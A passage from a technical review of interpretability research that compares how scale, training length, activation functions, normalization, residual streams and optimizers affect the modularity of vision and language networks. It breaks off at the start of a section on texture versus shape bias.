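If larger networks have more room for each feature, people should find their units easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this hypothesis, among others, on nine vision models. This is the test in which ResNet-50 narrowly led ViT-B/32. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were CLIP models trained on 400 million examples.

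The study sampled 84 random units from each model. Each trial showed two new images alongside nine that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. For each model, at least 63 people passed the quality checks and completed 40 trials each, so about 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were natural photographs. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model scored better than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest of them. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored worse. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but with natural photographs it had no visible relation to how well people understood the units. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor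 dataset size improves interpretability.

That conclusion is well supported as a statement about how developers have scaled vision models in practice. It is much less secure as a statement about size with architecture held fixed, since few pairs in the sample come close to isolating one factor:

| Pair | Main contrast | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | Width | Parameter count, perhaps recipe |
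| ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 | Depth | Pattern of connections, width |
| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B | Parameter count | Nearly everything about the design and recipe |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | Amount of data | Objective, kind of data, recipe |
| ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | Amount of data | Objective, kind of data, recipe |

The first pair is the best test of width, but a single pair of networks can't reveal a small effect or show how much the score varies when the same network is retrained with a new seed. In the last two pairs, an advantage from more data could have cancelled a disadvantage from the different objective.

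The measure could also miss a difference. Participants could partly succeed by elimination, and their baseline differed by about six points between two of these models. The standard test also used only the most and least activating images, so a unit that responds very strongly to dogs and moderately to boats would look clear. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme new images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply.

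More data may have changed which layers have the units that are easiest to understand. In CLIP ResNet-50, units in later layers were easier to understand than units in early layers (a rank correlation of 0.39 with depth), and in CLIP ViT-B the trend was stronger (0.64). The versions trained on ImageNet had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.26. The difference in objective could just as well have caused this shift as the amount of data. An average over the whole network would miss it.

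Based on the toy models, size may have made so little difference because a larger vision model learns more features along with its extra units, leaving the number of features per unit about the same. Checking this would require counting the features in a narrow and a wide version of the same network, which SAEs can't yet do reliably.

### Specialization over five thousand epochs

Research on width mostly examines networks at the end of training. Shi and colleagues also measured how modularity developed during training in their small fully connected networks. They calculated their specialization score M every 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), from 1,000 to 5,000, for 30 networks at each strength of the L1 penalty. At these checkpoints, they estimated each weight's effect from gradients instead of silencing the weights one by one, to save computing time.

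The table gives the median score in the deepest block of hidden weights.

| Strength of L1 penalty | After 1,000 epochs | After 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.874 |

Without a penalty, the median rose only modestly, to 0.277 by the end of training. Long training alone therefore produced little specialization in these networks. Training length mattered much more with a strong penalty, so its effect depended on regularization.

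The result also shows that a comparison can depend on when training stops. After 1,000 epochs, the networks with the strongest penalty lead those at strength 5 by 0.215, but after 5,000 epochs the lead is gone. The stronger penalty seems to have sped up specialization without raising its final level. If two architectures specialize at different speeds, one could likewise lead early in training and lose the lead later.

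With strong penalties, the second block's score levelled off at intermediate values while the deepest block's score rose. All of these trajectories come from one small fully connected design, so they can't show how long a convolutional network or a transformer would take, or whether its scores would follow the same pattern.

### Features that move during training

Järve and colleagues tracked the features of a vision transformer during training, but did not measure modularity. The network had 12 layers, each with 192 dimensions. At many points in training, they trained an SAE with 960 directions at every layer, on the vector that the network uses to classify the image. They then matched directions across layers and epochs by checking whether similar sets of images activated them.

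Some features migrated, meaning that the layer where they were easiest to detect changed by more than one. Most migration happened early in training, and most of it was towards earlier layers. In the regions with the strongest movement, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. At most about 4% of the features found at any one layer and epoch moved towards deeper layers. Features in deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow ones.

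Features also became more closely tied to single classes. In one part of the analysis, 8% of features from epoch 1 responded mainly to one ImageNet class, compared with 27% at epoch 100, 31% at epoch 200 and 33% at epoch 300. Most of the increase came in the first third of training. This doesn't measure modularity directly, because a class-specific feature isn't necessarily separate from other features, but it could easily affect scores based on how similar a unit's top images are.

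A comparison at a fixed layer and epoch could therefore measure two architectures at different stages of development. If a feature has already moved to layer 4 in one network but is still in layer 6 in the other, measuring layer 4 in both will make the second network appear to lack the feature.

Some of the apparent movement may come from the SAEs. Järve and colleagues trained each SAE for a fixed time instead of until it stopped improving. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which recovered almost none of the known features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests. A feature that an SAE misses at one layer and finds at another would seem to move. Järve and colleagues also leave repeated runs from several seeds to future work.

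The broad pattern was similar on ImageNet and on the smaller dataset. Järve and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the smaller set also has broader classes and fewer test images. The large difference in the number of steps is another reason for caution.

### Equal steps, equal loss or equal compute

Because features change during training, comparing two networks of different sizes requires a rule for when to stop training each one. Researchers commonly train both for the same number of steps, to the same loss, or with the same amount of compute. For a transformer, they usually estimate training compute as six operations per weight per token.

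In an invented example, a narrow model with 100 million weights trains on 10 billion tokens and ends with a loss of 3.1. A model of the same depth but twice the width has about 400 million weights. Both use the same batch size, so training steps are proportional to tokens.

| Rule for the wide model | Tokens | Compute, relative to the narrow model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 10 billion | 4 times | 2.8 |
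| Equal loss | 3 billion | 1.2 times | 3.1 |
| Equal compute | 2.5 billion | 1 time | 3.15 |

Matching the two models by training steps, loss or compute would compare the same narrow model with three different versions of the wide one. If they train for the same number of steps, the wide model learns more, and its better predictions might explain a difference in modularity. If they are matched by loss, the wide model has had fewer than a third as many updates, so slow processes such as the specialization in Shi and colleagues' networks have had less time. If they use the same compute, the wide model gets a quarter of the steps and has a slightly higher loss than the narrow one.

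The rules can diverge even more between architectures, because weight sharing means that two networks with equal parameter counts can need very different amounts of compute per image. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. On a 56 × 56 map, it uses each weight 3,136 times, which takes about 116 million multiplications. A fully connected layer with the same number of weights uses each one once, so it takes only 36,864 multiplications.

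### Width changes how much a network learns per step

A narrow and a wide network don't get equal training even if they train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves in one update, but the effect of those movements on a unit depends on how many weights feed into it.

Suppose a unit receives *n* inputs of typical size 1, and the optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η regardless of the size of its gradient. Before training, the weights have random signs, so their contributions largely cancel, and designers choose their size to give the unit an activity of about 1. But the weight updates all push the activity in the direction that lowers the loss, so their effects add up to a change of about η × *n*. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the activity of a unit with 100 inputs by about 0.1, and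 that of a unit with 1,000 inputs by about 1, as much as its original activity.

Under plain gradient descent, widening a network can reduce how much its hidden features change during training. With the usual starting weights, the learning rate in a wide network has to fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width, to keep the output stable. The change in each hidden unit then shrinks as 1/√n, so making the network four times as wide halves how far each unit moves in a step. An extremely wide network can fit its data while its hidden features stay almost where they started. Its modularity score would then mostly reflect its random starting weights.

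Maximal update parametrization, introduced by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, is meant to correct this. It sets the size of each layer's starting weights and its learning rate according to width, so that one step changes the activity in every layer by a similar amount in narrow and wide networks. With Adam, it divides the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers by the width. In the example above, if 0.001 is right for 100 inputs, a layer with 1,000 inputs gets 0.0001, and both units change by about 0.1. The method is called "maximal" because it aims to let every layer learn as much as it can without its activity growing out of control as the network widens.

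The correction equalizes the size of the changes, but two networks could still learn different features. In its basic form, it also doesn't correct for depth. It is still a useful check on any trend with width. If wider networks are more modular under a fixed learning rate, and the trend disappears when the layers' updates are matched, the cause was probably the amount of feature learning rather than the extra room for features.

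## What happens when one part of an architecture is changed alone?

Two networks can match in data, recipe and size and still differ in many parts of their architecture. "Convolutional" and "transformer" are names for bundles of such parts, as a comparison of a typical ResNet with a typical vision transformer shows:

| Part | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU throughout | GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only inside the MLPs |
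| Normalization | Batch normalization | Layer normalization |
| Residual connections | A ReLU acts on the sum after each block | No activation function acts on the sum |
| Locality | Each layer combines neighbouring positions | Attention can combine any positions |
| Weight sharing | The same filter everywhere, with a fixed weight for each neighbour | The same matrices everywhere, but the mixing proportions depend on the content |

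A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block. The two families also overlap. Among convolutional networks, VGG has no residual connections and ConvNeXt uses layer normalization.

Results from Saha and colleagues suggest that the families may be divided in the wrong place. They ran retrieval tests on the content and style subspaces of many downloaded image models. The style ratio below is the rate at which an image's nearest neighbours share its style in the style subspace, divided by the same rate in the content subspace. The content ratio swaps the roles of style and content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

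| Model | Family | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt Base | Convolutional | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Swin Base | Transformer | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| ViT Base, trained with labels | Transformer | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| ViT Base, trained without labels | Transformer | 14.0 | 7.7 |

ResNet-50 resembles the four other ResNets in the study, but it differs from the remaining convolutional networks as much as it does from the transformers. Convolution alone can't explain this, because VGG and ConvNeXt are also convolutional, and residual connections alone can't either, because ConvNeXt and the transformers also have them. But the models were also trained differently, and the two ViTs show that training can more than double the content ratio. To find out which part is responsible, researchers have to change one part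 and keep everything else the same.

### Softplus and tanh

Some of the cleanest experiments of this kind change the activation function of small recurrent networks. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on a range of cognitive tasks and found groups of specialized units in networks with softplus, but not in networks with tanh. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative, while tanh outputs values between −1 and 1.

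Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new analysis. Every network had 256 units and learned the same 11 tasks with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. Both kinds of network reached over 95% accuracy on every task. The main analysis covers two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

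Yang and colleagues' measure of specialization compares how much a unit's activity varies during each task:

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A is the variance during task A and V_B the variance during task B. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialized if this value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance is more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of the softplus units were specialized and 30% of the tanh units.

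A unit can vary during a task without the network needing it, so Saha and colleagues also used ablation. They write the activity of all 256 units as a vector h and transform it with a matrix Q into z = Qh. Some coordinates of z form a block for task A, others form a block for task B, and the rest belong to neither. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

1. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
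2. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the space, so a block can be any subspace, but the blocks must be perpendicular to one another.
3. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

The levels are nested, because reordering is a special case of rotation (if rotation includes reflection) and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map.

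The linear level can also separate functions whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that in a hypothetical network with two units, function A uses the direction (1, 0) with strength *a* and function B uses the direction (0.8, 0.6) with strength *b*, so the activity is (a + 0.8b, 0.6b). A linear map can recover *b* from the second number and subtract its contribution from the first to get *a*. Setting *a* to zero and mapping back gives (0.8b, 0.6b), which leaves B unchanged. No pair of perpendicular axes can separate the two functions completely. For example, removing the first unit eliminates *a* but also removes part of B's activity, and removing the second leaves part of *b* mixed with *a*.

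To score a decomposition, they ablate each block in turn while the network runs, and compute the double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = smaller targeted drop − larger collateral drop, or 0 if this is negative

A targeted drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose block they removed, and a collateral drop is the loss on the other task. A second experiment provides an example. Ten tanh networks saw motion and colour signals together and had to report one of them, depending on a cue. With a linear map, the average accuracies were:

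| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The targeted drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37 here. Scores from different tasks therefore can't be compared directly.

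For the two unrelated tasks, the scores were:

| Level | Softplus | Tanh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

In the tanh networks, the unit-level score rose only to 0.08 when Saha and colleagues searched for a better way to assign units to tasks. A rotation or a linear map revealed much more separation. More than half of the unit-level difference between activation functions disappears when a linear map is allowed, so most of that difference seems to be about whether the networks' functions line up with individual units.

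The remaining difference of 0.23 could mean that tanh networks separate the two functions less well, or it could come from the search for Q. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must separate the tasks at least as well as the best rotation. Yet the softplus networks scored 0.70 with a linear map and 0.73 with a rotation, so the search doesn't always find the best map. Saha and colleagues also don't report how much these scores vary across random seeds. In the motion-and-colour networks, which also use tanh, rotations scored close to zero and only more general linear maps worked. The level at which modularity appears therefore depends on the task as well as the activation function.

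Dorrell and colleagues' theory may explain the advantage of softplus at the unit level, because its argument for separate units requires nonnegative activity. But the argument also requires pressure to keep activity and weights small, and Saha and colleagues list no penalty that would provide that pressure.

### Could the learned map create the separation?

The design gives some protection against a Q that only seems to separate two tasks, which training might always be able to find because a 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 entries. Saha and colleagues train Q so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block, but they test it using the original network. After setting a block to zero, they map the activity back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue with its own weights. They measure accuracy on trials that they did not use to train Q.

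They also ran two controls on the motion-and-colour networks. In one, they replaced each learned map with random maps that stretch space by the same amounts but in different directions. In the other, they trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

| Map | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned from the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |

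Tasks that share a computation provide a further check, because a method that could create separation artificially should separate them too. In one such pair, both tasks require comparing two stimuli, which are shown together in one task and separated by a delay in the other. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear score was 0.052 for softplus and 0.000 for tanh. For another pair, in which one task adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to, the scores were 0.048 and 0.002.

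These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the double dissociations, but the linear level still isn't equivalent to the other two. In some of the image-model experiments, the learned maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Two subspaces that need such a map may be almost parallel, so a small error in locating one could disturb the other. Perpendicular subspaces would be a safer kind of modularity for someone who wants to edit a network.

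The motion-and-colour networks also show why ablation is necessary. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal quite well, explaining 77% of the variance, and another did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a direction that predicts a signal isn't necessarily one the network relies on. The same caution applies to the retrieval tests in which ResNets did badly.

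### Softmax linear units

In language models, an early attempt to change the activation function alone aimed to make neurons easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU in a transformer's MLPs with an activation function they call SoLU. GELU is approximately x × sigmoid(1.7x), which depends on one neuron at a time. SoLU makes the neurons of a layer compete:

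SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger values taking disproportionately large shares. Multiplying each value by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) roughly the same but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. This should encourage features to line up with neurons.

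Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with 1 to 64 layers and otherwise kept the hyperparameters of the ordinary versions. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding an extra layer normalization after it restored their performance, so the final design changed two parts of the architecture.

For five model sizes, evaluators judged 60 neurons from each version without knowing which version they came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text that strongly activated it, and called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion weights, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance.

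A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 neurons, but normalization may account for a substantial part of the improvement.

Other evidence suggests that features which didn't line up with neurons remained in the network. Layer normalization rescales the whole vector, so it can enlarge a spread-out feature that SoLU has just made small. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and one of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after the normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if the network still used hidden, overlapping features.

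Layer normalization cancels any factor common to the whole layer, including the softmax denominator. With the extra normalization, SoLU therefore computes the same function as x × eˣ would. The denominator changes the activations that evaluators look at but not the network's output, so part of the higher score might come from measuring the neurons at a more favourable point.

Elhage and colleagues later wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their metric. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it is monosemantic when it responds strongly, but they may not represent the rest of its behaviour well, especially in a design that favours clear strong activations. The experiment is good evidence that changing the MLP can make more neurons appear interpretable in transformers with up to 40 layers, but it isn't evidence that the features became easier to separate.

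### Batch and layer normalization

Normalization rescales a layer's activity to keep it in a stable range. Batch normalization and layer normalization both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Batch normalization calculates these separately for each channel over many images, while layer normalization calculates them across the channels for a single input.

Suppose a layer has four channels with activities (8, 0, 0, 0). Layer normalization turns them into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), and gives exactly the same result for (80, 0, 0, 0). Under batch normalization, if the first channel normally has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an activity of 8 becomes 7 and an activity of 80 becomes 79. One channel can therefore dominate the layer much more easily under batch normalization. In a real layer, which has hundreds of channels, layer normalization also lets a channel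 stand out, but it limits how far.

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) studied how image classifiers combine evidence from different parts of a picture. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest were blurred. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

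A network with a high count adds up evidence and loses confidence gradually as patches disappear, which Jiang, Khorram and Li call compositional behaviour. When the count is low, the network needs particular combinations of patches, so removing one can make its confidence collapse. ResNet-50 had a count of 297 per image, the Swin transformer had 7,268, and ConvNeXt had 5,360. ConvNeXt is convolutional, like ResNet-50, so convolution alone does not explain ResNet-50's low count.

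To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues trained altered versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. First they reduced the area each layer draws on, by shrinking ConvNeXt's filters to 3 × 3 and Swin's attention windows to 4 × 4 in its first two stages. Then they replaced the layer normalization in these versions with batch normalization, or with group normalization, which normalizes channels within groups. None of the changes reduced accuracy.

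| Version | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalization | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Shorter range, layer normalization | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Shorter range, group normalization | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Shorter range, batch normalization | 673 | 943 |

Shortening the range lowered the count by about 40% in both designs. Changing from layer to batch normalization lowered it by about a further 78% in both, a factor of about 4.5. With the shorter range, Swin's count is about 1.4 times ConvNeXt's under either normalization. So for this measure, normalization matters much more than whether the network uses convolution or attention.

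Larger patch sets have more subsets to count. In ConvNeXt, the sets averaged 6.56 patches with layer normalization and 6.50 with batch normalization, so set size doesn't explain the effect of batch normalization. With group normalization the sets averaged 7.96 patches, so part of that version's high count may come from its larger sets.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few large activations dominate the decision. In the last block of the ConvNeXt versions, the most active channels did dominate more with batch normalization than with the alternatives, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Changing how a network is trained can also have a similar effect, without any change in normalization. The transformer DeiT-S had a count of 2,408, but a version trained to imitate a convolutional network had only 468.

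These results are about how networks make decisions, not how modular their features are. A network could have one unit for a dog's ears and another for its snout, each perfectly monosemantic. The count would be high if the final layer added up the evidence from the two units and low if it required both at once, even though the two features would be equally separate.

Jiang and colleagues also took the image regions that mattered most to one network and showed only those to another. Networks responded best to the regions that mattered to others in their family. The ConvNeXt and Swin versions with new normalization stayed close to their own families. Changing normalization therefore didn't make the networks rely on the same parts of the image, even though it greatly changed how they combined evidence.

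### Why a residual stream need not favour single units

The parts considered so far act on each unit separately or compare units with each other. A transformer's residual stream is different because layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, which can absorb any rotation of the stream.

Let h be the vector in the stream, W_in a matrix that reads from it, and W_out one that writes to it. Choose any rotation R and its transpose Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation. Replace h with Rh, every W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and every W_out with R W_out. A layer now reads

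W_in Rᵀ R h = W_in h

which is what it read before. It then writes its usual output in rotated form, so the stream remains Rh throughout. The network gives the same answers, but every coordinate of the stream now has a different meaning. If coordinate 7 carried exactly one feature before the rotation, that feature may now be spread over all the coordinates.

A later matrix generally can't undo a rotation if there is an activation function between them, because rotating before the activation function gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the activities (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). This is why ReLU channels and MLP neurons have a privileged basis. Such a basis makes it possible for features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. Tanh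 networks also have a privileged basis, yet their functions don't line up with units.

The argument also clarifies what convolution contributes. An ordinary convolutional filter combines all the channels linearly at each position, so the filters can absorb a rotation of the channels as long as it is the same everywhere in the image. Locality and weight sharing make positions special, but they give no reason for a single channel to carry a single feature. That reason has to come from other parts, such as the ReLU. (Depthwise convolution, which ConvNeXt uses, is an exception because it filters each channel separately.)

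Residual connections can therefore have different effects in the two families. *Residual Streams*, an undated blog post, argues that the stream has a privileged basis in image models because their blocks apply a ReLU just before adding their output. In the standard ResNet, the ReLU comes just after the addition, but it still acts on each channel separately. This difference between the families could explain why Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in ResNets.

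### An optimizer effect that looks architectural

Some coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers are statistically unusual, although the rotation argument predicts that none should be. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried to find out why.

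They trained a transformer with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes had extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A few extreme coordinates raise it sharply. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are +1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers and the last is 20, the kurtosis is about 73.

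The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in most layers. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell almost exactly to 3, as the theory predicts. The extreme values therefore belong to particular axes. Three sets of experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Standard layer normalization depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own scale. A version without these features performed just as well, and the extreme values remained.
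- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes more convenient than others. But rotating the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss.
- In another model, a fixed random rotation separated the axes of the stream from those in which the layers do their calculations. The model learned as well as before. The stream's kurtosis was now about 3, while the extreme values appeared in the axes that the layers used.

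The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so its step doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam moves only the first weight. If the problem is rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves both weights by as much as it moved the first one before. The rotated step is about 1.4 times as long, although the problem is the same.

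Elhage and colleagues attribute the effect to Adam only tentatively, because they reached that conclusion by elimination and another mechanism might contribute. In an online discussion, Diego Caples explains that models trained with plain gradient descent would not show the effect, because that method treats all directions alike and a feature is very unlikely to start out on an axis by chance. He also guesses that a model trained first with Adam and then with plain gradient descent would keep its special axes, since nothing would push the features away from them. It is still unclear how Adam's separate treatment of each weight leads to special axes.

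This matters for comparisons because researchers often train convolutional networks and transformers with different optimizers. A study that measures single coordinates could find special axes in a transformer and attribute them to attention when the optimizer caused them. A coordinate with extreme values may still respond to many things, so a special axis isn't necessarily a monosemantic unit. Extreme values can also distort a measure that gives more weight to large activations. The optimizer could therefore make a transformer seem more or less modular, depending on the measure.

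### Which parts change modularity itself?

The number of links is the clearest case of an architectural part that changes functional modularity itself, at least at the extreme sparsity that made Béna and Goodman's small recurrent sub-networks specialize. Convolution also removes links, but between distant positions rather than between channels, so there is no comparable reason to expect functions to occupy separate channels.

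Changing the activation function mostly affects how well features align with individual units. Replacing tanh with softplus in the recurrent networks made a large difference to units and a smaller difference to subspaces, which may not be real. SoLU made more transformer neurons look interpretable, but features still seem to overlap. Neither result is evidence that a network with less interpretable units must have less separable functions.

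For a residual stream, the rotation argument is stronger than an experimental result. A rotation can destroy monosemantic coordinates, but it leaves the double dissociation between two subspaces exactly the same. If Adam creates special axes, it also changes how features align with the coordinate axes. The kurtosis experiments don't test whether it affects how well functions separate.

It isn't yet clear which group normalization belongs in. It has a large effect on how image classifiers combine evidence, and it may have contributed to the clearer neurons in the SoLU models. Bau and colleagues also found fewer concept detectors in AlexNet with batch normalization, but that count depends on alignment, so it can't show whether the underlying functions became harder to separate. Ablating matched subspaces in Jiang and colleagues' versions of ConvNeXt and Swin would test this, since the versions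 differ in little besides normalization.

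## Which controlled comparisons could settle the question?

Experiments that change one part of an architecture usually use one training recipe and one dataset. To find out how much of the difference between convolutional networks and transformers comes from architecture, researchers would have to vary the recipe, the data and the size as well. They would also have to decide what "comes from architecture" means, because several reasonable definitions give different numbers.

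### Defining the architectural effect

Let M be a network's score on some measure of modularity. It depends on the architecture A, the data D, the objective O, the regularization R, the scale S and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples:

M = f(A, D, O, R, S) + seed noise

Anything else in the recipe, such as the optimizer or augmentation, must either stay the same throughout or join the list.

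In any one setting of D, O, R and S, the effect of architecture is the difference in average M between two architectures. The main effect is the average of that difference over all the settings in the experiment. Architecture interacts with another factor if the difference changes when that factor does. In this invented example, modality is the only other factor:

| Invented scores | Images | Text |
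|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The main effect of architecture is 0.15, the average of the two gaps. The interaction is 0.10, the amount by which the gap is wider on text.

Suppose we want to know how much of the 0.30 gap between the convolutional network for images and the transformer for text comes from architecture. If we change the architecture first and then the data, architecture accounts for 0.10 and data for 0.20. If we change the data first, architecture accounts for 0.20 and data for 0.10. Both calculations are correct, so architecture has no single share of a gap when the factors interact. Averaging the two results for architecture gives 0.15, but the choice to average is a convention.

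The main effect also depends on which settings are averaged. If four-fifths of them used images, it would be 0.12. It can even be zero when architecture matters a lot. If the convolutional network scored 0.60 on images and 0.40 on text, and the transformer did the opposite, architecture would change the score by 0.20 on either kind of data, but the main effect would be zero with images and text weighted equally.

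Some interactions exist only on one measurement scale. If two architectures score 0.2 and 0.1 in one setting and 0.4 and 0.2 in another, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same. A reversal of the ranking, like the one that weight decay produced in Filan and colleagues' small networks, remains under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so it is safer evidence of an interaction.

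### Three fair comparisons

Two architectures can compete on equal terms in at least three ways:

- **The same recipe.** Both train with identical settings. Any difference comes from architecture, but only under that recipe, which may suit one of the two much better.
- **Each architecture's own best recipe.** This shows what a developer gets by choosing an architecture together with the training it needs. The difference includes the effect of the recipes.
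- **Equal task performance.** The researcher picks networks that do the task equally well, so that a difference in skill can't explain a difference in modularity.

These comparisons can give different answers. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) found this for a different property. It compared how well ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, classified images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. Both networks had trained on such images. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly.

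| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the convolutional recipe | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| Both with the transformer recipe | Unstable or failed | 40.3% |
| Each with its own recipe | 32.3% | 40.3% |

ResNet-50 and the transformer tied when both used the convolutional recipe, but mainly because that recipe harmed the transformer, lowering its accuracy on unaltered images from 66.5% to 59.9%. ResNet-50 failed with the transformer's optimizer and was unstable with its augmentation. When each network used its own recipe, the two were about equally accurate on unaltered images, and the transformer was 8 points more accurate on attacked ones.

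Bai and colleagues then closed the gap by replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, which raised its robustness to 40.3%. They count GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe and conclude that transformers are no more robust to these attacks. But an activation function is fixed before training, which makes it part of the architecture. On that definition, the same experiment shows that the gap came from the architecture, but not from attention. Researchers studying modularity could likewise draw opposite conclusions from one result, so they need to define in advance which parts count as architecture.

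Matching two networks on accuracy does not control for differences in how they were trained. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S have similar numbers of weights, and after ordinary training with their own recipes they had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). But when an attacker pasted textured patches onto the images, DeiT-S got 47.7% right and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. This gap was largely due to augmentation. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, its accuracy on the patched images rose to 49.1%.

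Accuracy is also partly a result of architecture, so equalizing it can mean comparing networks at different stages of training.

Training both architectures with the same recipe comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture, provided that researchers repeat the comparison under several recipes, including at least one developed for each architecture. Comparing each architecture under its own best recipe is also useful, but both then need an equal tuning budget, and researchers should choose the recipes by validation accuracy, never by modularity score.

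### Cases where closer control changed the verdict

A long dispute about texture shows how much a conclusion can change. Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. Their test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the percentage of its answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture.

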